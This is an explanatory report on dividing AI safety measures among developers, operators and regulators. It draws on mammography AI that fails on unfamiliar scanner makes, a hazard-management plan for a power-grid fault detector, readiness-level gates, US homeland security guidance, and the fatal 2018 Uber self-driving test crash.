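# Who must reduce which AI risk, and when: assigning safety measures to developers, operators and regulators in safety-critical sectors

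## Hazards, responsible parties and stages of maturity

AI systems now read medical scans, carry passengers in driverless cars and look for faults on power lines. Failures in safety-critical sectors like these can injure or kill people. The company that builds the system, the organisation that uses it and the public body that oversees them both share the work of preventing such failures, so somebody has to decide which of them takes each precaution. When a precaution is taken matters as much as who takes it, since a measure that is enough for a laboratory prototype may be far too little once thousands of people depend on the product. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power each divided these responsibilities long before AI arrived, and each is now adapting that division.

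### A scan-reading model and one make of scanner

One hazard in breast screening is small enough to trace from start to finish. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) built models that sort mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) into dense and non-dense. Dense tissue can hide a tumour and is associated with a higher risk of cancer. One model was trained only on images from Hologic scanners, another only on images from General Electric (GE) scanners, and another on an equal mix of Hologic, GE and Siemens images.

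The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dense case above a randomly chosen non-dense one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The Hologic model scored 0.98 on Hologic images, and the GE model scored 0.97 on GE images. The Hologic model scored only 0.56 on GE images, but 0.90 on Siemens images. The GE model scored only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes. Luck in the choice of training images cannot explain gaps of that size, because five more Hologic models, each trained on fresh data, all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images.

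Products on the market have the same weakness. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. Using the same score threshold for flagging images from every machine, the software flagged 90.5% of the cancers on both Siemens and GE images, but 65.7% on Philips images. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, but an executive at the detector's maker told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which is consistent with the lower figure.

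This can happen even when nobody is careless, because developers use the images they can get. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a British research collection of about 40,000 screening studies that is 71% Hologic, 21% Siemens and 7% GE.

The developer, the hospital and the regulator can all do something about the hazard, and their options change once the product has its approval.

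| | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train and test on every make the product will meet; publish results for each make | Retrain for new scanners; warn customers; withdraw the product from a make on which it fails |
| Hospital | Ask what the training images were; run the software silently on its own images, with no effect on care | Set the threshold for its own scanners; recheck after each scanner upgrade; switch the software off |
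| Regulator | Demand results for each make; limit the approval to the makes tested | Collect incident reports; inspect; restrict or withdraw the approval |

Risks can remain even when the work in the left-hand column is done well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screenings from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The team then ran it silently at 12 London sites. In the two services involved, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The original threshold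 was based on images from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. Engineers call this drift, meaning that performance changes because the data or setting no longer match those the system was built for.

### Hazard, risk and the order of preference among measures

Safety engineers use "hazard" and "risk" to mean different things. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The training set is a hazard because it contains scans from only Hologic machines. The risk depends on how many women are scanned on other makes, how often the model errs on those scans, and how much harm a missed cancer or needless recall causes. A hospital that has only Hologic machines can use the model with almost none of this risk until it replaces a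 machine with another make.

A mitigation is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. Some risk always remains, and the guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is tolerable.

ISO/IEC rank mitigations in a set order. The designer should first change the product to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Changes to the product itself come first because they tend to last, whereas guards can fail or be defeated and people do not always follow instructions.

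For the scanner problem, removing the hazard means training on every make of scanner in use. An engineered safeguard would read the make and software version from the data file that accompanies each image, and reject any combination the developer has not tested. Procedures are the last tier, such as a line in the manual that rules out GE machines, or a radiologist who looks again. Human oversight, in which a person watches a system and can correct or stop it, belongs to this tier. It is also the easiest measure to write down, which may be why it appears so often.

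All of these measures can fail. The mixed model of Hickman and colleagues performed best overall, but on GE images it did worse than the model trained only on GE images. The safeguard depends on the data file, and Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) warn in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that these files can be incomplete or wrong. Their audit of 498 British machines also found that each manufacturer stores its image-processing settings in a different place, often as an alphanumeric code with no key.

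*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with general-purpose models. The evidence it reviews suggests that filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to belong in the top tier, can work for specialist scientific knowledge but works poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The order is best treated as a presumption about which measures will last, and test results can overturn it.

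### Three roles, and three meanings of "responsible"

The developer, also called the manufacturer, provider or applicant in legislation, designs the AI system or places it on the market. The operator, called the deployer, licensee or service provider in legislation, uses the system in its own work. The regulator is the public body that sets the rules, grants or withdraws permission and supervises use.

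One organisation may hold two of these roles. A hospital that trains its own model is both developer and operator. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that sorts AI incidents by who was involved, likewise counts a company that tests its own unreleased product as both provider and deployer. Combining the roles removes a check, because there is no separate customer to question the developer about the training data.

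"Responsible" has several meanings, so knowing each party's role does not settle who is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate the tasks that come with a role, moral responsibility for what happened, and legal liability, and it distinguishes all three from merely being a cause. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, puts the distinction as three questions: whose duty was it to do something about this, who is answerable for it, and who is liable?

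Suppose a hospital physicist is assigned to recheck the AI after every scanner upgrade, and an engineer installs an upgrade without telling her. She could not have known that a recheck was due, so under the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for blame, she is the wrong person to blame for the result, and whoever should have told her is a better candidate. Legal liability has separate conditions. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. The hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it was not at fault itself.

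Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a potential "liability sink", the last person in a long chain and often the easiest to sue, who takes the blame for a bad recommendation from a system that others built and bought. Their criteria for assigning tasks fairly offer partial protection. A task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties.

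*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method. It maps who holds each safety task, then searches the map for tasks that nobody holds, tasks that two parties hold, and tasks whose holder never heard about them. Such a map would show the physicist's case before anyone was harmed.

### Four tests for assigning a measure

A measure should go to a party that can carry it out. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who requires any controller, human or machine, to be able to observe and change the state of the thing it controls. The party therefore also needs information about the system's state. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), sets much the same two requirements for legal duties and adds technical and financial resources.

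Cost is another test for deciding who should take a precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts a 1932 American case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although going without one was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The court weighed a precaution against a loss, and the same reasoning favours giving the duty to the party that can take the precaution at the lowest cost. The last test is whose work an outsider can check, because a duty that leaves no trace is easy to drop when money or time runs short.

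The tests often give different answers about who should deal with a hazard, as one scanner upgrade shows. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which the upgrade changed image sharpness so slightly that people could hardly see it, but the AI then recalled about four times as many cases. Resetting the threshold returned the recall rate to normal.

The developer can retrain the model. A hospital will rarely have enough labelled cases to do this, but it can adjust the threshold within weeks or switch the software off.

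No party has all the information. The scanner's manufacturer, which fits none of the three roles, knows what the upgrade changed, but its release notes are not always complete. The hospital knows when the upgrade happened. The developer knows which images it trained the model on, but the developer in the Swiss study had not published a detailed account of them.

A developer can fix the model once for every customer, whereas each screening unit would have to repeat the work. But new training images are slow to gather, because ideally an image counts as normal only after the woman's next screening, which in Britain comes three years later. The developer's fix is therefore cheaper over a decade, although measures at the hospital are cheaper in the short term.

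Checking is the hardest of the four to satisfy. Before a sale, an assessor can review the training set and the results for each make of scanner. A hospital's monitoring also leaves records, but mostly of recalls, which show up within weeks. Missed cancers can take years to surface. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on images from one make of scanner and applied them to images from another. When thresholds set on GE images were applied to Philips images, false alarms rose by 63% to 442%, which any hospital would notice. In the reverse case, cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%, and false alarms also fell. A hospital that watched only its recall rate could mistake that for an improvement.

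Assigning measures one by one therefore makes more sense than making one party responsible for a whole hazard. Here the developer would test across scanner makes and disclose the results, the scanner manufacturer would give notice of upgrades, and the hospital would recheck its threshold after each upgrade, against known cancers as well as recalls. The regulator would make the disclosure compulsory, because a single hospital has little power to obtain it.

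### Three senses of maturity

When a safety measure is due depends on the system's maturity, which can mean its development stage, its permitted autonomy or its record in use. Development stage runs from idea through prototype to finished product, and engineers often grade it in technology readiness levels. Permitted autonomy is how much the system may do without a person, and aviation regulators classify AI by it. The record in use is what has happened since the system entered service.

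A system can be far along in one aspect of maturity and barely started in another. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from 2021 to 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison was not randomised. The product was finished and had a long record, but its autonomy was low because two radiologists still read the images.

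Google's system in the London trial was nearly the opposite. Its developers intended it to replace the second human reader, which would give it much more autonomy, but in live clinics it had been run on 9,266 cases without affecting any patient's care.

The German record would not justify giving that product the second reader's job, because the figures describe radiologists working with software and are weak evidence of how the software performs alone. A good record may also belong to a version no longer on sale, since developers regularly update AI products that already have clearance, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* points out. A gate, meaning a review that a system must pass before it moves to the next stage, therefore needs to specify which kind of maturity it measures.

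### The safety case and the forms of checking

At a gate, somebody has to argue that the system is ready, and in many sectors they do so with a safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They point out that the same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, while in a factory the main need may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

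The case for the mammography software would start from its operating domain, the conditions under which a system is designed and permitted to work. These would be specific makes of scanner, software versions and ages of women. Test results for each make of scanner would support the claim that the software detects cancer well enough with it. The case would also include the claim that a named person rechecks this after every upgrade. If the hospital bought a different make of scanner, everyone could see which part of the argument no longer held.

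Developers in many sectors begin the safety case early and revise it throughout the system's life. Ryan and colleagues note that it can also serve as evidence of due diligence after an accident. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful, at least for general-purpose AI, because a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety where hazards are hard to define. The hazards in mammography are better understood, but few people would have thought to include a barely visible change in image sharpness in the safety case beforehand.

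Who examines the argument varies. Under self-declaration, the developer reviews its own work and signs a statement that it meets the rules. This is quick but gives outsiders little evidence to judge the product by. Under independent assessment, an outside body reviews the evidence. Under regulatory approval, a public authority must approve the product before it goes into use. McDermid and colleagues observe that scrutiny is generally more independent when the potential harm is greater.

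Other checks come after a system has entered use. In an inspection, officials check whether the operator does what it promised, such as rechecking thresholds. Officials depend heavily on post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about how a system performs in use and acting on it. In the London trial that evidence was noisy. Screening detected cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women, and results swung from week to week.

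Investigating an incident after harm has occurred can reveal causes that earlier checks missed. In May 2016 a Tesla using its "Autopilot" driver-assistance feature failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. Dobbe recounts that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that the car's design allowed long disengagement from driving and that its automation could not identify a crossing truck. Such findings help only if somebody acts on them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction.

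## An AI fault detector on a power grid: from a list of hazards to an assigned and timed plan

A power line that falls on dry ground or brushes a tree may leak too little current for ordinary protective equipment to switch it off, so it stays live and can start a wildfire. Engineers call this a high-impedance ground fault, and even specialists find it hard to spot in the measurements. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that searches recordings of voltage and current for such faults. When it finds one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do and may shut down the grid. The researchers, all at the engineering company Siemens, used the project to try out a method for finding and treating AI hazards.

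### Twenty-four hazards with three labels

Schnitzer and colleagues define an AI hazard as a root cause that can stop a system from doing what its designers intended. They compiled 24 such hazards from earlier research, including wrong labels in the training data and hardware that cannot keep up with the software. They classified each hazard by life-cycle stage, mode and level.

Each hazard's stage shows when the team should deal with it. The stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. Some hazards belong to several stages. A poorly defined operating domain, for instance, can cause damage at every stage except modelling.

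A hazard's mode determines how it is assessed and treated. Technical hazards have metrics and treatments, which software can sometimes apply automatically. One such hazard is overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Socio-technical hazards, such as harm to privacy, also have metrics, but people have to decide which ones reflect the values at stake. Procedural hazards are mistakes in how people work, such as choosing an unsuitable type of model. They have no metrics, so the developer writes down the reasons for each choice and a second person reviews them.

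A hazard's level indicates who must act on it. A system-level hazard, such as wrong labels in the training data, lies in the software and is mainly the AI developer's responsibility. The developer can correct the labels without consulting anyone in the control room. An application-level hazard, such as "inappropriate degree of automation", also involves the hardware or the surroundings, so a wider group that includes domain experts must deal with it. A data scientist should not decide alone whether software may cut the power to a town, because that decision depends on what else is on the line and how quickly a crew can get there.

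The level is a rough guide, though. Nineteen of the 24 hazards are at system level, including data drift. As with the scanner upgrade, the developer can retrain the model but may not know what has changed, because the electricity company (the utility) has the new recordings and knows when it has rebuilt a substation. No label on the list points to a regulator.

### From the list to a documented treatment

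At each stage of the life cycle, the team repeats three steps: identification, assessment and treatment. The team first picks out the hazards labelled for that stage, and data scientists and domain experts drop the ones that do not apply and record why. They then choose a metric for each remaining hazard and a limit that the result must meet. Finally, they treat every hazard that exceeds its limit and measure again, because treating one hazard can make another worse. They stop when the system meets every limit or when they conclude that it cannot. If it cannot, they warn the developer, and the system needs further safeguards. They document each decision so that an auditor can follow it.

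Schnitzer and colleagues tried this on the fault detector by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions. They worked through four of the 24 hazards.

They ruled out discriminatory bias, perhaps too quickly, because the training data contained only voltage and current. If most of the recordings came from one region's lines, households elsewhere could get worse protection from fires. A careful team would probably still catch this under another entry on the list, insufficient data representation.

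Lack of robustness needed more work. A deliberate attack on the detector's input seemed extremely unlikely because it would take so much effort, but noisy measurements were a real possibility. Under the plan, data scientists and grid experts would make an altered copy of the data, mainly by simulation, and agree on how much worse the detector could perform on it. If it did worse than that, they would retrain it on the altered data and then recheck its overall performance, since making a detector more robust often reduces its accuracy.

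The third hazard was too little transparency for the detector's users. A neural network gives no readable reasons for its output. No number captures how transparent a system is, so the team considered what the users, who are grid experts, would need to know. It chose a dashboard that displays the measurements behind each alarm.

The last hazard was data drift. Temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so a detector trained in one place may do worse in another, and climate change could slowly reduce its performance even if it never moves. The treatment was to retrain the model with recordings from any new location, then compare new recordings with the training data at fixed intervals.

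The use case established that people on a real project could follow the method's steps and get sensible answers from them. The evidence is much too weak to support Schnitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the use case showed the method's effectiveness. The decisions were simulated in an interview, the retraining was hypothetical, and the paper gives neither a numerical limit nor a miss rate before or after treatment.

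### Drawing who controls whom

The dashboard displays measurements only when the detector raises an alarm. If the detector misses a fault, the person at the screen has nothing to check. A team that considers hazards one at a time can easily overlook this gap.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for complex engineered systems, is a way of finding such gaps. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and define the boundary of what they can control. A builder repairing a roof, for example, can fence off that roof but not the neighbour's.

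They then draw a diagram of controllers, which can be people, organisations or programs. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show the feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause the unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a controller's incorrect model of the situation, and use these explanations to write safety requirements.

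Rismani and colleagues did not explicitly include governance in their own diagrams, but they expect the method to work there because engineers in other fields have already used STPA for that purpose. Extended in this way, a diagram for the fault detector would have at least four human controllers:

- The control-room engineer can disconnect a line. It is unsafe to leave a faulty line live, to cut a healthy line that feeds a hospital, or to reconnect a line before a crew has found the fault.
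- The utility's managers decide where the detector runs and how many people watch it. It is unsafe to cancel line patrols because the software has had a good year.
- The developer releases new versions. It is unsafe to release one in the fire season without testing it on this utility's recordings.
- The regulator permits the detector's use. It is unsafe to permit it nationwide on evidence from a single network.

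The upward arrows, which carry feedback, matter just as much. If a repair crew finds a fallen line that the detector missed, its report may go only to the maintenance department, and the developer will keep relying on the miss rate from the original tests. Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams in several of their cases. The remedy here is for the utility to report every missed fault to the developer, which a regulator could require. Managers and regulators therefore get tasks that the list of 24 hazards does not assign to them.

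The diagram can also show where people have oversight formally but not in practice. One of the cases was a Dutch system under development to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially it supports the doctor's decision, but Rismani and colleagues point out that the software effectively controls the doctor if a hospital requires doctors to act on its warnings. The same would happen on the grid if company rules required the engineer to disconnect a line at every alarm.

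Other industries have long used STPA, but the AI version has had little testing. The lead researcher applied it to the sepsis system, an insulin-dosing program and image generators for storyboards, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Students on a graduate course tried the guide. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's choices, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

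### Gates between the first idea and daily use

Even with a list of hazards and a control diagram, the team still doesn't know how much it must finish before each stage. Published advice on AI risk offers little help with this. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents into 23 groups under four headings (governance, technical safeguards, operations and transparency). Testing and auditing account for 127 measures and risk management for 125. Only eight concern staged deployment, which means releasing a system to more users, or giving it more capabilities, only after it passes safety checks. The documents mostly cover the most capable general-purpose models, with less on regulators, purchasers and users. The paper does not assess which measures work. A team can use it to find possible measures, but not to decide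 when each one is due.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) does provide a timetable. It adapts NASA's readiness levels for spacecraft into ten levels, each ending with a review. The reviewers, who change as the project matures, either pass the technology or list the work that remains.

| Level | State of the technology | What reviewers check | Who reviews |
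|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Theory, small experiments, then simulation | Sound mathematics, rigorous experiments, reproducible results | The head of the research team, then fellow researchers |
| 3 | Prototype | Code, interfaces, version control for models and data | Engineers join |
| 4–5 | Trial on real data, then handover to a product team | Usefulness, data quality, privacy, security; by Level 5, completion of all earlier tests | Product managers and domain experts join |
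| 6–7 | Finished code, then connection to existing systems | Legal compliance, product requirements, tests of critical scenarios | Software and quality-assurance engineers join |
| 8 | Final form, including silent runs on live data | Every requirement in turn, then a decision on whether to deploy | Representatives of everyone with a stake |
| 9 | In use | Performance and drift, at regular intervals | The system's owners and others with a stake |

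A system's maturity level is that of its least mature part, so a fault detector at Level 8 counts as Level 3 if its alarm link is still a Level 3 prototype.

A technology can also move down the levels, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback" and regard as a normal part of development. Engineers may discover a technical gap, or reviewers may send a component back. Some switchbacks are compulsory. The most important of these for safety applies to systems in use, where any change to a component sends it back to Level 7 or earlier. A developer who retrains the fault detector to correct drift must therefore repeat the integration tests and the final review before the new version goes live.

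That rule covers changes to the software, but two of the riskiest changes on a grid could leave the software as it is. The utility could install the same detector in a wetter region, or connect the alarm directly to the switch so that lines disconnect with no human decision. These decisions change the operating domain and the permitted autonomy, but readiness levels measure development stage. A plan for the grid needs to make either change grounds for going back to Level 7.

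The paper's examples come from the researchers' own work and include a recycling app, a meteor detector and a system that looks for defects in metal surfaces. In the metal project, the data differed enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and misses, so the team added recalibration to its routine release tests. Lavin and colleagues argue that teams without such a process often overlook such problems. They may be right, but the paper has no comparison group, and neither do the papers on AI Hazard Management and the AI version of STPA. A more convincing test would be to give the same system to several teams, have only some of them use the method, and compare the hazards they find with the failures that later occur.

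### A plan for the fault detector

The plan below illustrates how the three methods can be combined, though no utility has tried it. Each gate is the readiness level by which a measure must be in place.

| Hazard | Measure | Responsible party | Gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recordings come from too few networks and seasons | Collect recordings from every type of network in the operating domain | Developer; the utility supplies recordings | Level 4 | Miss and false-alarm rates for each network and season |
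| Noisy measurements hide faults | Retrain on noisy data, then recheck overall accuracy | Developer | Level 6 | Results on clean and noisy data against a limit set in advance |
| Engineers cannot tell why an alarm went off | Display the measurements behind each alarm; train the engineers | Developer builds the display; utility trains its staff | Level 7 | Trial in which engineers judge real and false alarms |
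| Missed faults raise no alarm | Review recordings from lines that the detector passed as healthy | Utility | Level 8, then continuously | Share of planted test faults that reviewers catch |
| Conditions drift away from the training data | Compare new recordings with the training data every month; retrain if they diverge | Utility sends recordings; developer compares and retrains | Level 9; retraining returns the detector to Level 7 | Drift log and test results for each new version |
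| The utility extends the detector to a new region or lets it disconnect lines | Run it silently under the new conditions first | Utility's managers request the change; developer tests it | Back to Level 7 | Results of the silent run, signed by both parties |
| Reports of missed faults never reach the developer | Make reporting compulsory and inspect the records | Regulator | Before permission for routine use | Incident reports matched against repair records |

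Several rows list two parties, which is a risk because each may assume that the other is doing the work. Splitting the task helps. For drift, the utility sends recordings on a fixed date, and the developer compares them and reports back. If the recordings do not arrive, both parties know that the utility has not done its task.

Work on the first row has to begin long before its gate. A developer cannot test on real recordings at Level 4 unless a utility has agreed to share them, so the contract has to cover data when the product barely exists. The last row has no equivalent among the gates of Lavin and colleagues, where the reviewers all belong to the project or have a stake in it. A regulator would have to add that gate.

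### What a human check is worth

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much the plan relies on the people who review recordings. Suppose a grid has 500 of these faults a year and the detector misses 2% of them, which is 10 faults. If the reviewers catch 80% of those, 2 remain. The general formula is:

remaining faults = faults per year × miss rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

People tend to check less carefully as they get used to a machine that is nearly always right. If the share of faults that reviewers catch falls to 40%, 6 faults remain, which triples the residual risk even though the software performs as well as before.

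The utility's own records could easily hide this. Attentive reviewers would log 8 missed faults a year and inattentive ones would log 4, so a manager who reads only the log would conclude that the detector had improved. The table includes planted test faults for this reason. By mixing recordings of known faults into the review queue, the utility can measure the reviewers' catch rate directly.

Improving the detector helps in both situations. With a miss rate of 1%, it misses 5 faults, of which 1 remains after a careful review and 3 after a careless one. This fits the international guide's preference for changing the product before relying on people. The faults the software misses will often be the faintest ones, which specialists also find hard to see, so assuming that specialists catch 80% of them is probably generous.

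A low miss rate is hard to prove before deployment. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the developer would need to test the detector on about 150 representative faults without a miss. Even a detector that misses 0.5% of faults would pass that test slightly less than half the time. Real recordings of rare faults are scarce, so much of the evidence at Level 8 may have to come from simulation, and a cautious reviewer would also ask for a silent run.

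### Official guidance and expert opinion on who should act

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also divided these duties in its November 2024 framework for AI in critical infrastructure. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* lists the framework's five roles: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, owners and operators of infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector. The utility would be an owner and operator, and its regulator would belong to the public sector. Adding the cloud provider is useful because a detector that runs on rented computers fails if those computers fail.

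The framework covers 16 sectors, so it is much less specific than a plan for one detector. It is also voluntary for companies, as Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported.

DHS intended to revise the framework as the industry changed, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). The framework grew out of the department's AI Safety and Security Board. DHS ended all advisory committee memberships on 20 January 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), and abolished the board that March with its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

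The framework appears to have remained in place after the board ended. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, still listed it in *Partner AI Publications* in September 2025, and in December 2025 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gave its status as "adopted" in *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*. There is no sign of a revision. Related guidance has stalled too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that DHS fix gaps in its instructions for assessing AI risks in these sectors, including how to identify a risk and judge its level. GAO listed that recommendation as open when DHS had paused a wider infrastructure policy and expected no final guidance on that policy before June 2026.

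*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

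Those results only partly apply to the grid. The maker of a fault detector is a specialised developer and the utility is a deployer, while the strongest agreement concerned other actors. The rating also combines three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. For drift on the grid, the answers differ, because the developer can retrain the model but the failure could happen because the utility did not report a rebuilt substation. Even if both were rated highly, neither would know from the rating what to do. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures work, and they add that disagreement about responsibility is largely a matter of values, so more data would not settle it. The experts did clearly put regulators among the parties most responsible for AI risks. This affects the plan, because a team that relied on the 24-hazard list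 alone would assign the regulator no tasks.

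## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018: an immature system that relied on one person

The plan for the grid detector relies on people to check a machine that is nearly always right. Uber used the same arrangement in 2018, when it tested a self-driving system on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to catch the system's mistakes. On the night of 18 March, the test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

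The system was a prototype. Uber had added its own sensors, computers and software to a Volvo XC90, and the software did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 350 feet ahead. She was walking steadily across the road from the left, but the software kept reclassifying her.

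| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
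| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Two design choices explain most of this. Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could not work out that the object was moving sideways. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began a one-second pause. Uber had added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when the pause started. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within Uber's limits on braking. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

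The pause probably mattered less than the confusion before it. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests a car braking within that limit from the 1.2-second mark would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency brake worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The brake prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham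 Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down there. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

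### Who held which safeguard

Uber was both the developer and the operator, so there was no separate customer to ask why the factory brake was off.

| Party | Safeguard in place | Safeguard missing or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber as developer | Object detection; automatic braking within limits | Prediction of people crossing mid-block; hard braking to soften a crash; an early alert to the driver |
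| Uber as operator | Three weeks of training; a ban on phones; a camera facing the driver | A second person in the car; regular review of the video; a dedicated safety manager |
| Safety driver | Instructions to watch the road with hands and foot near the controls | Attention to the road |
| Volvo | Collision warning and automatic braking in manual mode | The same protection while Uber's software drove |
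| Arizona | Traffic law; a rule that someone must be able to direct the car | An application and expert review before testing |
| Federal regulator (NHTSA) | Voluntary guidance on 12 safety topics | Compulsory safety reports that officials evaluate |

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees, one to drive and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

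Merging the jobs removed a safeguard without changing the driving software, so a review of the software alone could have missed it. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the manager who ran the tests also had to judge their risks.

No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so disabling it broke no federal rule. Arizona did not require an application to test, and under an order of 1 March 2018 only companies testing with nobody in the car had to submit a written safety statement. Uber always had somebody in the car, so it submitted nothing. The state was in effect relying on the driver too, but it never asked how Uber kept its drivers attentive.

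### Why watching is a weak safeguard

The planted faults in the grid plan guard against what researchers call automation complacency, the fading attention of people who supervise automated systems. The NTSB reviewed studies that found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can have a less attentive supervisor. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

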